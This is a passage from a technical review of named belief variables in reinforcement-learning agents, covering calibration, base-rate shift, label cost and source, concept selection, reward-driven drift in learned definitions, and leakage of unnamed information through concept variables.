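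What the head learns can depend on the agent's policy, though. Suppose the agent decides at the lamp and walks to the door only when the lamp is unlit. In the training data, every agent at the door has passed an unlit lamp, and 22% of those doors are locked. The head would learn to output 0.22 at the door, even with no lamp in view. This is correct as long as the policy stays the same. If someone places the agent at the door instead, the correct probability is 0.5, but the head still outputs 0.22.

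Memory removes this dependence on the policy. Humplik and colleagues prove that, given the full record of what the agent observed and did, the posterior is the same whichever policy produced the record. Their belief network has a memory, so they could train it on data from older versions of the policy. *GAIT* (2026) notes a related problem in walking robots, where developers usually train estimators on data from a single walking policy, which leaves their accuracy under other policies uncertain.

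### Rounding and averaging

Oguntola and colleagues define the locked-door variable as either 0 or 1, although their cross-entropy loss needs a probability. If a designer rounded the output, no information would be lost after a single look at the lamp, since the action network could learn that 1 stands for 0.73. Rounding would lose information when there is more evidence.

Suppose the agent takes two independent looks at a flickering lamp. The probability that the door is locked is 0.08 after two unlit readings, 0.43 after one of each and 0.88 after two lit ones. Only 0.08 is low enough to justify trying the door, and an agent that follows these probabilities earns 3.72 on average. Rounding turns both 0.08 and 0.43 into "unlocked", so the agent can't tell those cases apart. It then does best by trying the door in both, which earns 3.48 on average, less than the 3.6 it could earn from one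 look.

When the fact is a number, squared error has a different problem, because the ideal output is the average of the possible values. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, built a task in which a simulated four-legged robot hunts a target that hides in one of two dens. The dens lie on opposite sides of the arena's center, and the one closer to the center is just enough more likely that the target's average position is the center, where there is no den. A head trained by squared error would output the center as the target's position. Policies that received only the average and covariance of the belief caught the target in 29% of episodes, while those that received richer descriptions of the same belief caught it in 70 to 75%.

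Gupta and colleagues also tried training the network that encodes the belief before training the policy. In a variant where the robot sees the target only at close range, they used the target's position as the label. One type of network fell from 59% success to 30% or less, while the other two changed much less. In a number-guessing task, they used the whole posterior over 50 numbers as the label and then held the encoder fixed. All three types reached 87%, up from between 22% and 57%. A label that keeps the uncertainty seems to help when the task depends on that uncertainty.

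### When the share of locked doors changes

A posterior includes the base rate, meaning how common locked doors were in training. Suppose 90% of the training doors were locked and the lamp worked as before. Then

$$\Pr(\text{locked}\mid\text{lit}) = \frac{0.8\times0.9}{0.8\times0.9+0.3\times0.1} = 0.96, \qquad \Pr(\text{locked}\mid\text{unlit}) = \frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.7\times0.1} = 0.72.$$

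These outputs are correct in training. But if the agent moves to a building where half the doors are locked, the head still outputs 0.72 for an unlit lamp, when the correct probability that the door is locked is 0.22. An action network that takes the detour whenever the output is above 0.4 then takes it every time and earns 2 instead of 3.6.

Anyone who knows both base rates can easily correct this error. The lamp multiplies the odds by the same factor in both buildings, but the starting odds were 9 to 1 in training and are now even. Dividing the head's odds by 9 corrects 0.72 to 0.22, provided the lamp itself hasn't changed.

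### Measuring calibration

A head is calibrated if, when it outputs 0.7, the door is locked about 70% of the time. The usual check sorts outputs into bins, compares the average output in each bin with the share of locked doors, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs. The result is called the expected calibration error.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the output and the 0/1 label. As *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) points out, a network trained by squared error on such labels is already minimizing it. The log score is the average cross-entropy. Both are better when lower. (The version of the Brier score in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* adds up the errors for "locked" and "unlocked", which doubles the figures here.) Four heads, tested where half the doors are locked, would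 get these scores:

| Head | Output, lit | Output, unlit | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Rounded | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | infinite |
| Trained with 90% locked | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The head that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and useless, so a low calibration error doesn't show that a head is useful. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows that every proper score splits into a calibration part and a part called refinement, which depends on how well the outputs separate the cases. For the head from the 90% building, the Brier score of 0.33 consists of 0.14 for miscalibration and 0.19 for refinement. The ideal head has the same refinement of 0.19, which is why the odds correction can completely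 restore the head from the 90% building.

*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) divides a system's log score by the log score of one that always outputs the base rate. A ratio above 1 means the system does worse than if it ignored its input, and the paper recommends recalibrating such a system or throwing it away. The head from the 90% building has a ratio of 1.41.

Hu, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *ICMAPE*, give the most direct measurement of how well calibrated such estimates are in trained agents. In their task, five players choose among three slot-machine arms, and an arm gives no reward when more players pull it than its hidden capacity allows. An inference network, trained by cross-entropy on the true capacities, turns the team's record into a posterior over the 125 possible combinations of capacities. Over 10,000 runs, the expected calibration error was 0.0065 and no bin was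 off by more than 0.02, which is very close to what the derivation predicts.

The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. When Hu and colleagues changed how often the arms gave rewards, accuracy fell as low as 0.67 in some settings, against a target of 0.9. Part of this drop may come from weaker evidence, since arms that rarely give rewards also reveal less. Hu and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration for these settings. The players don't read the posterior when they act. Its confidence determines their reward during training, and it supplies the team's final answer.

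In robotics, the design in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) is closer to a belief variable. A network learns to estimate the robot's velocity by minimizing squared error against the simulator's true value. The policy receives this estimate with no indication of its likely error. *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (2026) adds a calibrated region around the velocity estimate, with coverage of 95.3% on a 53-meter sequence from a real four-legged robot. This region feeds a state estimator, so the result doesn't show that a trained policy makes good use of it.

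Even a calibrated probability can describe the wrong event. *FOCUS* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, observes that a foot can slip while touching the ground. In that case, the probability of contact doesn't indicate how far the robot should trust the speed it infers from that foot.

A belief's calibration can also be checked only if the belief gives the probability of a specific event. In *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models*, Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel (2026) give a robot policy a "belief" of 256 numbers, which it learns without labels by predicting future observations. The policy's success rate rose from 32.5% to 77.5% with this belief, but none of the 256 numbers is such a probability, so their calibration can't be checked.

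### A door relocked out of sight

A perfectly calibrated head can still be wrong in individual episodes. Suppose the agent finds the door unlocked and leaves, and in 10% of episodes a caretaker then locks it unseen. The label becomes 1 in those episodes, but the head's input is the same as in the other 90%, so the ideal output is 0.10 in every episode. When the door has been relocked, that output is a false belief in the everyday sense, but it is still what a good head should produce. A head that detected the relocking would be more worrying, since it would have to be using information the agent cannot observe.

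The belief should also change with the time since the agent last looked. If the caretaker has a 10% chance of locking the door in each hour, and nobody unlocks it, the probability that the door is locked $n$ hours after the agent saw it unlocked is $1 - 0.9^n$. After five hours this reaches 0.41, and the agent should take the detour even though it has seen nothing new. A head can track this only if it has some record of how long ago the agent looked.

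*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes an experiment of this kind with agents that had no named beliefs. Each agent had to reach a subgoal in a maze and then collect a preferred object, and it could see only a five-by-five patch around itself. When it reached the subgoal, the objects swapped places with probability 0.1. A swap out of view did not affect the agent's internal state or its next action, which the researchers took as a sign of a false belief. The agents had encountered such swaps in training, and they later corrected course.

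A test designer can also base labels on the evidence an agent has seen instead of on the true state. In *SpatialToM* (2026), one agent sees two similar objects, and another agent then moves one of them. If the first agent misses the removal and sees no later sign of it, the reference answer for its belief is the object's original location. If it misses the removal but sees a similar object arrive somewhere else, the reference answer is "uncertain".

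### Training on the belief state itself

In a simulator with known probabilities, the belief state can serve as the label. Nguyen and colleagues did this with the robots described earlier, in a design they call the Belief-Grounded Network. They add one term to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

$$H(b,\hat b) = -\sum_s b(s)\ln \hat b(s),$$

where $b$ is the true belief state and $\hat b$ is the network's reconstruction of it. With the lamp lit, every episode now has the label 0.73. The earlier derivation applies with $p = 0.73$, so the ideal output is the same as before, and the difference is in the noise. An average of 100 labels of 0 or 1 typically misses 0.73 by about 0.04, while the belief label is exact from the first episode. It doesn't protect against a change in base rates, because the simulator's own base rate goes into the calculation.

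The price is that someone has to compute the belief state throughout training. Nguyen and colleagues' four classic problems have between 57 and 807 states, and for the robot tasks they divided positions into discrete steps to keep the calculation manageable. In the Hallway problems an agent with very noisy sensors and movements looks for a goal. In RockSample a rover earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one, and its sensor gets less reliable with distance. These are the average returns over ten runs:

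| Problem | History only | History, with belief reconstruction | True belief as input | Planner with a full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Hallway-2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 7.79 | 14.14 | 13.94 | 17.75 |
| RockSample, 5 rocks | 6.23 | 14.71 | 15.22 | 19.20 |

In the three finger tasks, the robot had to grasp the top plate of a stack, push the right-hand one of two bumps, or find and grasp the larger bump, all by touch. It got a reward only for complete success. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is why the policy with the true belief as input fell behind: it had nothing to learn from until it first succeeded, while the reconstruction loss gives a training signal at every step. Adding that loss to the policy with the true belief closed about half the gap, so part of the benefit comes from the extra training signal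 rather than the information in the belief. The policies trained with reconstruction succeeded every time on a real robot arm, without further training.

The policy does not take the reconstructed belief as input; the reconstruction is only a side output of the layer that also produces the action. The critic is a separate network with its own reconstruction, so one agent has two reconstructed beliefs, which may disagree. In the two-bump task, plots of the reconstruction matched the shape of the true belief, with small errors in magnitude. This is good evidence that the layer producing the reconstruction contains the information, but it does not show how much of that information the action depends on.

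Humplik and colleagues' design lies between this one and a true belief variable. Their policy reads the belief network's second-to-last layer, which they chose because it contains more information than the output. The output is therefore computed from what the policy reads, but the policy can also use information in that layer that the output doesn't show.

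## Who chooses the beliefs, and where do the labels come from?

The labels in the previous sections mostly came from a simulator, which a robot in a real building doesn't have. Someone first has to decide which properties get a variable, such as whether a door is locked but not how it is painted. Then someone has to look at what the robot recorded and write down which doors were locked.

### The price of labeling every state

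In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) trained the concept policy of Zabounidis and colleagues on five simulated tasks, using between 1 million and 15 million labeled states per task. In one task, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Its 12 named variables include the positions of the agent, the key and the door, and whether the door is open. Training took 4 million labeled states. At 30 seconds per state, a person would need about 17 working years to label them all.

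Ye and colleagues' training method, LICORICE, earned 99% of the best possible reward in DoorKey with 300 labeled states. At 30 seconds per label, labeling them would take two and a half hours.

### How LICORICE spends its labels

The method divides the label budget into rounds. For DoorKey there are two rounds of 150 labels, and each round has five steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment. The program keeps each state it visits with probability 0.1, until it has a pool of 1,500 unlabeled states.
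2. Five separate belief networks train on the labels collected so far.
3. The program ranks the pool by how much the five networks disagree and asks an annotator to label the top 20 states.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the round's labels run out.
5. The policy's own belief head trains on all the labels. Its weights then stay fixed while the action network learns from reward by PPO.

For a fact with a few possible values, the disagreement about a state $s$ is

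$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\,g_i(s) = c\,],$$

where $g_i(s)$ is the answer of network $i$ and the bracket is 1 if that answer is $c$ and 0 otherwise. If three networks answer "open" and two answer "closed", the disagreement is 0.4. If all five agree, it is zero, and the program saves the label for another state. For continuous quantities, such as the angle of a pole, the program uses the variance of the five predictions.

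Labels are collected in rounds because an untrained agent rarely gets through the door, so labels collected only at the start would mostly cover states where the door is closed. Skipping states at random helps because consecutive states are nearly identical.

Fixing the head in step 5 keeps reward from distorting the reported beliefs, as the blocked gradients do in Oguntola and colleagues' design. But for facts with discrete values, the action network receives only the most probable value. A 0.73 probability that the door is locked would reach it simply as "locked", which loses information, as described in the previous section. This does little harm in DoorKey, where the picture shows the whole grid.

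Ye and colleagues took the true labels from the programs' source code or the games' memory, as a stand-in for a perfect human annotator. They also tried labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can answer questions about images. In the table, reward is shown as a share of what a policy earned when it received the true facts directly. Error is the share of belief values that were wrong, except for the cart, where it is the mean squared error.

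| Task | Labeled states | Reward, true labels | Error, true labels | Reward, GPT-4o labels | Error, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 100% | 0.02 | 6% | 0.25 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 0.05 | 83% | 0.31 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 300 | 99% | 0.00 | 88% | 0.13 |
| Boxing (Atari) | 3,000 | 100% | 0.05 | 22% | 0.98 |
| Pong (Atari) | 5,000 | 100% | 0.24 | 13% | 0.71 |

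The choice of which states to label matters a good deal. When Ye and colleagues used the 300 DoorKey labels on the first 300 states the agent met, the policy earned 46% of the possible reward and got 46% of its belief values wrong. When they labeled randomly chosen states instead, it earned 89% and got 27% wrong. The most useful part of the method varied by task. With a single round, the cart policy earned only 53%, while the DoorKey policy did no worse.

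In Pong, a policy trained with only 1,000 labels earned 99% of the reward, although 65% of its belief values were wrong. Strict scoring accounts for part of that error rate. Pong's variables have between 88 and 704 possible values, and a near miss counts as an error, whereas in Boxing anything within five pixels counts as correct. Still, a designer who watched only the reward would have stopped at 1,000 labels and missed these errors.

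### Labels from an annotator who can't see the lock

GPT-4o mislabeled whether the DoorKey door was open in 38% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Across all 12 variables its error was 30%, and the belief head trained on its labels had an error of 31%. Random mistakes would have partly canceled out in training, so the similar error rates suggest that GPT-4o made similar mistakes about similar pictures and that the head learned them. With only 300 labels, though, even random mistakes would not have canceled out much.

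An average error also doesn't show where the mistakes fall. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which concept bottlenecks sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types. A simulated expert and a language model each corrected the predicted concepts, and each was right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

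Newer models may label better. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to answer yes-or-no questions about a robot's camera images, such as whether the bread is inside the microwave. It trained concepts on these answers and used those concepts in the robot's decision rules, which were learned from an expert's choices. Performance dropped substantially on all four tasks when the labels came from CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. Wen and colleagues still expect errors on subtle visual states and complex spatial relations.

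Partial observability creates a labeling problem that better vision doesn't solve. The head in the earlier example learned to output 0.73 for a lit lamp from labels that recorded the lock's actual state. If an annotator sees only what the agent saw and writes down the likelier answer, the label for a lit lamp is always "locked", and the head learns to reproduce that guess by outputting 1.

The annotator could wait to see whether the door opens when the agent tries it. But a sensible agent tries the door only when the lamp is unlit, so this method never produces a label for a lit lamp. Someone would have to test the doors that the agent avoided. This problem hardly arises in the experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, because the answers are mostly visible in the pictures.

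### Which facts deserve a variable

Designers usually choose the list of beliefs by judgment and trial. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose concepts include relations between objects. Human experts pruned the list of concepts, as *CDE* (2025) notes. A language model proposed the concepts for Wen and colleagues' robot, and people reviewed them.

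*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) replaces this judgment with a calculation. A policy that acts only on named variables has to treat two states alike if every variable has the same value in both. Leaving out a variable therefore merges states, and the variable is worth including if the merged states require different actions.

The calculation uses action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the average total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Suppose doors come in red and blue, and the payoffs are those of the original door problem:

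| Door | Value of trying the door | Value of the detour | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, locked | −10 | 2 | Detour |
| Blue, locked | −10 | 2 | Detour |
| Red, unlocked | 10 | 2 | Try the door |
| Blue, unlocked | 10 | 2 | Try the door |

The distance between two states is the largest difference between their values for the same action, and the error $\varepsilon$ of a list is the largest distance between any two states that it merges:

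$$D(s,s') = \max_a \lvert Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\rvert, \qquad \varepsilon = \max_{s,s'\ \text{merged}} D(s,s').$$

A list that contains only the lock merges red doors with blue ones, but their values are identical, so the error is 0. Listing only the color merges locked doors with unlocked ones and gives an error of 20. By this criterion, the list should include the lock and omit the color, even if red doors are locked more often than blue ones. In that case the color is useful evidence about the lock, but the belief head can get it from the image without a separate variable for it.

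Raman and colleagues use an existing theorem to limit how much reward a list can cost:

$$V^{*}(s) - V_{\text{list}}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The left side is the reward lost by using the listed variables instead of the full state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The door problem has a single decision, so $\gamma$ can be 0, and the bound for the color-only list is 40. The real loss is at most 8, when the door is unlocked and the agent takes the detour. The bound is much looser in longer tasks: with a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, even an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 200, while the total reward in DoorKey-style grids is at most 1. The bound is therefore informative mainly when $\varepsilon$ is zero or very close to it, in which case using the list loses almost no reward.

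The bound also counts differences in value between states even when the best action is the same. Suppose an unlocked door leads to a prize of either 10 or 5. Trying the door is better than taking the detour in both cases, so an agent loses nothing by confusing them, but the distance between the two states is 5. Raman and colleagues use the full action values because the guarantee depends on them. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, must also separate 75% of the sampled pairs of states whose best actions differ, where that is possible.

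The algorithm takes a bank of candidate variables and a limit on how many to keep, then searches for the selection that leaves the smallest total distance between merged states. Finding the best selection is hard in general, but few of the possible combinations of values occur in practice. In Pong, 200,000 steps of play produced 1,951 combinations of the 228 candidates, and the search took under ten minutes. The version used in the experiments omits a constraint that the proof of optimality relies on, because the constraint made the results worse.

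Decision-Relevant Selection also needs action values, so it requires an ordinary policy already trained on the task. That policy can be mediocre. In MiniGrid, the family of grid tasks that includes DoorKey, the action values from a policy trained for only 100,000 steps were good enough.

Raman and colleagues kept a quarter of the candidates in each of five tasks and compared the result with three simpler ways of choosing. When the variables were always correct, their selection earned the most reward in four tasks. It beat the best alternative by 159% in the cart task, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, but did poorly in Pong. The MiniGrid selection contained, on average, three of the four variables for the agent's direction and one of the two for whether the door is open. (One is enough, since "closed" is the opposite of "open".)

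A second version of the algorithm allows for belief heads that make mistakes. If a head is right with probability $\delta$ and its errors are independent, two states that differ in the named fact get different predictions with probability $\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$. The second version uses this probability to judge how well each variable separates states. The probability is 0.82 for a head that is right 90% of the time and 0.5 for a head that guesses at random, so a useless variable still gets some credit. With trained heads, at least 85% accurate in the cart task and 95% in the others, both versions performed best or close to it in all four tasks tested.

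The selected variables also did well when people could correct them. Raman and colleagues deliberately undertrained the agents, then replaced a random half of the belief variables with their true values. With these corrections, their first version beat the alternatives by 87% in MiniGrid, 40% in the cart task, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. But it was already ahead before the corrections, so these figures don't measure their effect. In the cart task, correcting half the variables raised its reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. They also give a theorem that better lists stay ahead after corrections, but they assume most of this conclusion by assuming that a list which is better with perfect variables is also better with imperfect ones.

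### What "left" came to mean

A designer who has chosen a name still has to define it. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that follow written rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". In earlier systems of this kind, experts wrote a separate definition of "left of" for every game. GRAIL gets a first definition from a language model and lets the agent revise it.

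The language model writes a short program that takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how true it is that one is left of the other. A small neural network with the same inputs then learns the agent's own version. This network is trained on reward, which reaches it through the rules, and on a penalty for disagreeing with the language model's program, measured over a grid of 49 by 49 positions. The designer can reduce this penalty as training goes on.

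In the Atari game Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, training made "left of the ladder" true in a horizontal band on the ladder's own platform. In Skiing, it made "left of the flag" true in a diagonal region uphill of the flag, because a skier has to steer before reaching it. The beliefs take these shapes because the policy's rules use them to choose actions. If a rule makes the player step right when "left of the ladder" is true, training for reward makes the belief true wherever stepping right increases reward, and walking toward a ladder on another platform doesn't increase it.

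In a simplified Kangaroo without enemies, revising the language models' definitions through learning more than tripled the agents' scores, from 1,112 to 3,540 with GPT-4o's definitions and from 910 to 3,625 with Claude's. These scores were close to the 3,683 of an agent with expert definitions. An agent that learned from reward alone, without a language model's definition, scored 1,280. During training, the agents reached more goals as their definitions moved further from the language model's.

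GRAIL deliberately lets reward change what a named variable represents, which Oguntola and colleagues took care to prevent. Sometimes the change is one a person would have wanted, such as taking the platform into account in Kangaroo, which the expert definition also does. But in some runs "left of the ladder" was true near a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" was biased toward the top platform, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. Shindo and colleagues report that such errors typically appear when the penalty is too weak. They freeze the definitions before training in the full game so that short-term rewards cannot distort them further. In full Kangaroo, the agent with definitions learned from Claude's had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the game's goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert definitions.

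The name "left" was the same in every run, so a reader can't tell from it which of these meanings the agent learned. GRAIL's definitions have only two inputs, so a person can draw each one as a map and check it, which isn't possible for a belief head that takes in a whole image. GRAIL also doesn't determine which beliefs to use, since it is given the relations, the rules and the objects' positions.

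### What a missing belief costs

In the flooded-detour example, a policy with no variable for the flood earned 0.3 instead of 1.8. Raman and colleagues measured a similar limit in the cart task. With two variables, the policy could not score above 38 out of 100; with three variables that were 95% accurate, it could reach 77. In MiniGrid, more accurate variables made training faster, and adding variables raised the reward the policy could eventually reach.

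Correcting the listed variables doesn't compensate for one that is missing. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot pictures, the robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointed or flat. One of their lists had variables for the six foot shapes in the training pictures instead of one for pointed feet, and 40% of the test robots had other shapes. For those robots, all six variables were correctly "false", so the list didn't record whether their feet were pointed. With every listed variable set to its true value, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With a complete list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

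Checking the variables' accuracy would not have revealed this gap, because every value was right. Someone who uses belief variables to find out why an agent failed can miss the same kind of gap. Suppose the lamp is lit, the lock variable is 0.73, and the agent takes the detour and falls into the water. The agent had the water in view, but its design gave it no way to act on that. Someone looking only at the lock variable may blame bad luck, because the value is correct and the detour is the better choice at 0.73.

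Raman and colleagues' distances could reveal some gaps of this kind. A dry detour and a flooded one differ by 12 in value, so if they match on every candidate variable, the bank must be missing a variable. But the published algorithm first groups states that match on every candidate, so it doesn't report these gaps.

The rules for writing a list can exclude important facts too. Wen and colleagues instructed their language model to list only concepts visible in a single image. This excludes facts about the past, such as whether the bread has already been heated, which are often the facts an agent needs beliefs about. In the bread-heating task, the robot got through an average of 36% of the steps before its first wrong choice, and 85% when it also received the concept values from the previous step.

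*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) says a predefined list can't realistically cover everything relevant in a reinforcement-learning environment, and adds a residual. The residual can restore the reward lost to gaps in the list, but a person reading the named variables still won't see the facts the list leaves out.

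## Can a belief variable carry more information than its name says?

Unnamed facts can reach the action network through a residual. They can also reach it through the named variables, because a number between 0 and 1 can encode much more than the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Suppose a guard, instead of a flood, blocks the detour half the time, with the same payoffs as before. The agent can see the guard, but its policy has one belief variable, for the lock, and no residual. An action network that receives only the correct probability for the lock can again earn at most 0.3, because when the lamp is lit that probability is 0.73 whether or not the guard is there.

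Now suppose the belief head outputs 0.73 when the detour is clear and 0.75 when the guard is there. The action network can learn to try the door whenever the variable is below 0.4 or above 0.74:

| Lamp | Guard | Correct probability | Belief variable | Action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | No | 0.73 | 0.73 | Detour | 2 |
| Lit | Yes | 0.73 | 0.75 | Try the door | −4.5 |
| Unlit | Either | 0.22 | 0.22 | Try the door | 5.6 |

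This policy earns 1.8, as much as one with a separate variable for the guard. Researchers call it leakage when a variable carries information that its label doesn't contain and a later layer uses that information. A calibration check would barely detect it here, because the shift gives an expected calibration error of about 0.006, similar to the 0.0065 that Hu and colleagues measured in a very well calibrated network. But someone who interpreted the variable by its label would conclude that the agent tries the door because it is slightly more confident that the door is locked.

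### The first demonstrations

The early evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray model with one concept at a time instead of ten. A variable that contains only its own concept should predict the arthritis grade about as well as the concept's true value. Models given one true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while one-concept models whose two stages trained together had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50. The best of these almost matched the jointly trained model with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42.

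When Margeloiu and colleagues trained the concept stage first, without using the grade, the error was 0.56 to 0.76, much closer to the error achievable with the true values. They therefore blamed joint training.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept variables can carry extra information even without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained a concept network to predict whether each picture showed a 4 and whether it showed a 5, so the correct answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell from its two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, when it should have been right 50% of the time because the correct answers to the 4 and 5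 questions were the same for every picture.

The concept network's outputs carried information about parity because they were small probabilities instead of exact zeros. These probabilities depended on how far each picture was from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances. The "is it a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the pictures vary, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 3s and 4s in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*. They got 67% accuracy from the probabilities and 50% after rounding them to yes or no.

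### Pressure to leak, and leakage by accident

If reward can change the belief head, as in Grupen's joint loss, the guard's 0.02 is a bargain. It raises the average reward by 1.5 and the average cross-entropy by about 0.0004, so the belief loss would have to count roughly 4,000 times as much as reward to make it unprofitable. Even then, a smaller shift might still pay. Near a correct probability $p$, a shift of $\delta$ adds about

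$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

to the cross-entropy. A shift one tenth the size therefore costs one hundredth as much, and an action network with large enough weights can still detect it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found something similar in classifiers. Giving the concepts more weight in a joint loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and at very high weights the models often failed to learn the task.

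The pressure on a named variable to carry extra information is strongest when the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent numbers, where the answer is yes if at least two are positive. They gave a jointly trained network named variables for the signs of the first two numbers only. It scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a network given the true signs of those two numbers scored 0.875. Each named variable also predicted the third sign, with a score of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed unit, or residual, doesn't necessarily prevent this. When they added one, the named variables still predicted the third sign with scores of nearly 0.7, and the new unit didn't reliably correspond to that sign.

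Blocking the reward gradients, as Oguntola and colleagues do, removes this pressure to encode the guard, and the belief loss then pushes 0.75 back toward 0.73. But the labels are noisy. If the head learns from 1,000 labels with the lamp lit, half of them with the guard present, the share of locked doors in the two halves will typically differ by about 0.03 by chance. A head flexible enough to fit this difference will reproduce it, and the action network, which still learns from reward, can use it. The chance difference is much smaller with millions of labels from a simulator, and larger with a few hundred handmade ones. The parity experiment also involved leakage without pressure, since the concept network had finished training before the parity task was introduced.

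### Why accuracy doesn't rule leakage out

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. Training a variable to predict its concept makes it encode information about that concept but doesn't limit what else it encodes. The variable could even encode the entire input and still predict the concept perfectly.

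They tested this by training classifiers to predict unlabeled properties of pictures from a model's internal variables, then calculating how much of the uncertainty about those properties the variables removed beyond what the true concepts explained. For task-relevant properties in computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the variables removed 18% in a concept bottleneck and 46% in an ordinary network. The figures were 28% and 35% for pictures of objects held by a robot arm, and 3.8% in both models for bird photographs. In the simple scenes, the bottleneck's variables also removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, even though orientation was useless for the task.

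The argument is weaker for belief variables that output a probability directly, because their ideal output is the posterior and nothing else. Perfect training would leave no room for information about the guard, but real training leaves some, especially where the head is nearly certain. If a concept is false, outputs of 0.001 and 0.0001 have almost the same loss, but a later layer can distinguish them.

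High accuracy can therefore hide leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that gets better at predicting whether a photograph shows a man by encoding a basketball team's name in the variable for "young".

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues define two scores. The concepts-task leakage of variable $i$ compares what the predicted concept $\hat c_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ each tell about the target $y$:

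$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

$I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the entropy of $y$, a measure of how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the variables. The interconcept leakage of a pair of variables compares how much they tell about each other with how much the true concepts do:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\ S(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - S(c_i, c_j)\bigr).$$

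Here $S(u, v)$ is the mutual information $I(u; v)$ divided by $\sqrt{H(u)H(v)}$, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

If variables for two unrelated doors start to move together, the second score rises.

Both scores were close to zero for models with rounded concepts and separately trained stages, where leakage should be absent. They also distinguished two classifiers of drawn shapes that both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the task. When Parisini and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one classifier lost no accuracy, while the other ended up 67 percentage points below the accuracy that the true concepts allow. The second classifier had the higher leakage scores. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

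Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a single quantity for the whole set of variables:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

The leakage measure is how much the predicted concepts help to predict the target when the true concepts are already known. It is estimated by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then comparing their log scores. In artificial data with a known ordering of leakage, the estimates generally followed that ordering, though a few were negative, which the true quantity can't be. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses almost the same formula, but with rounded concepts in place of the true ones.

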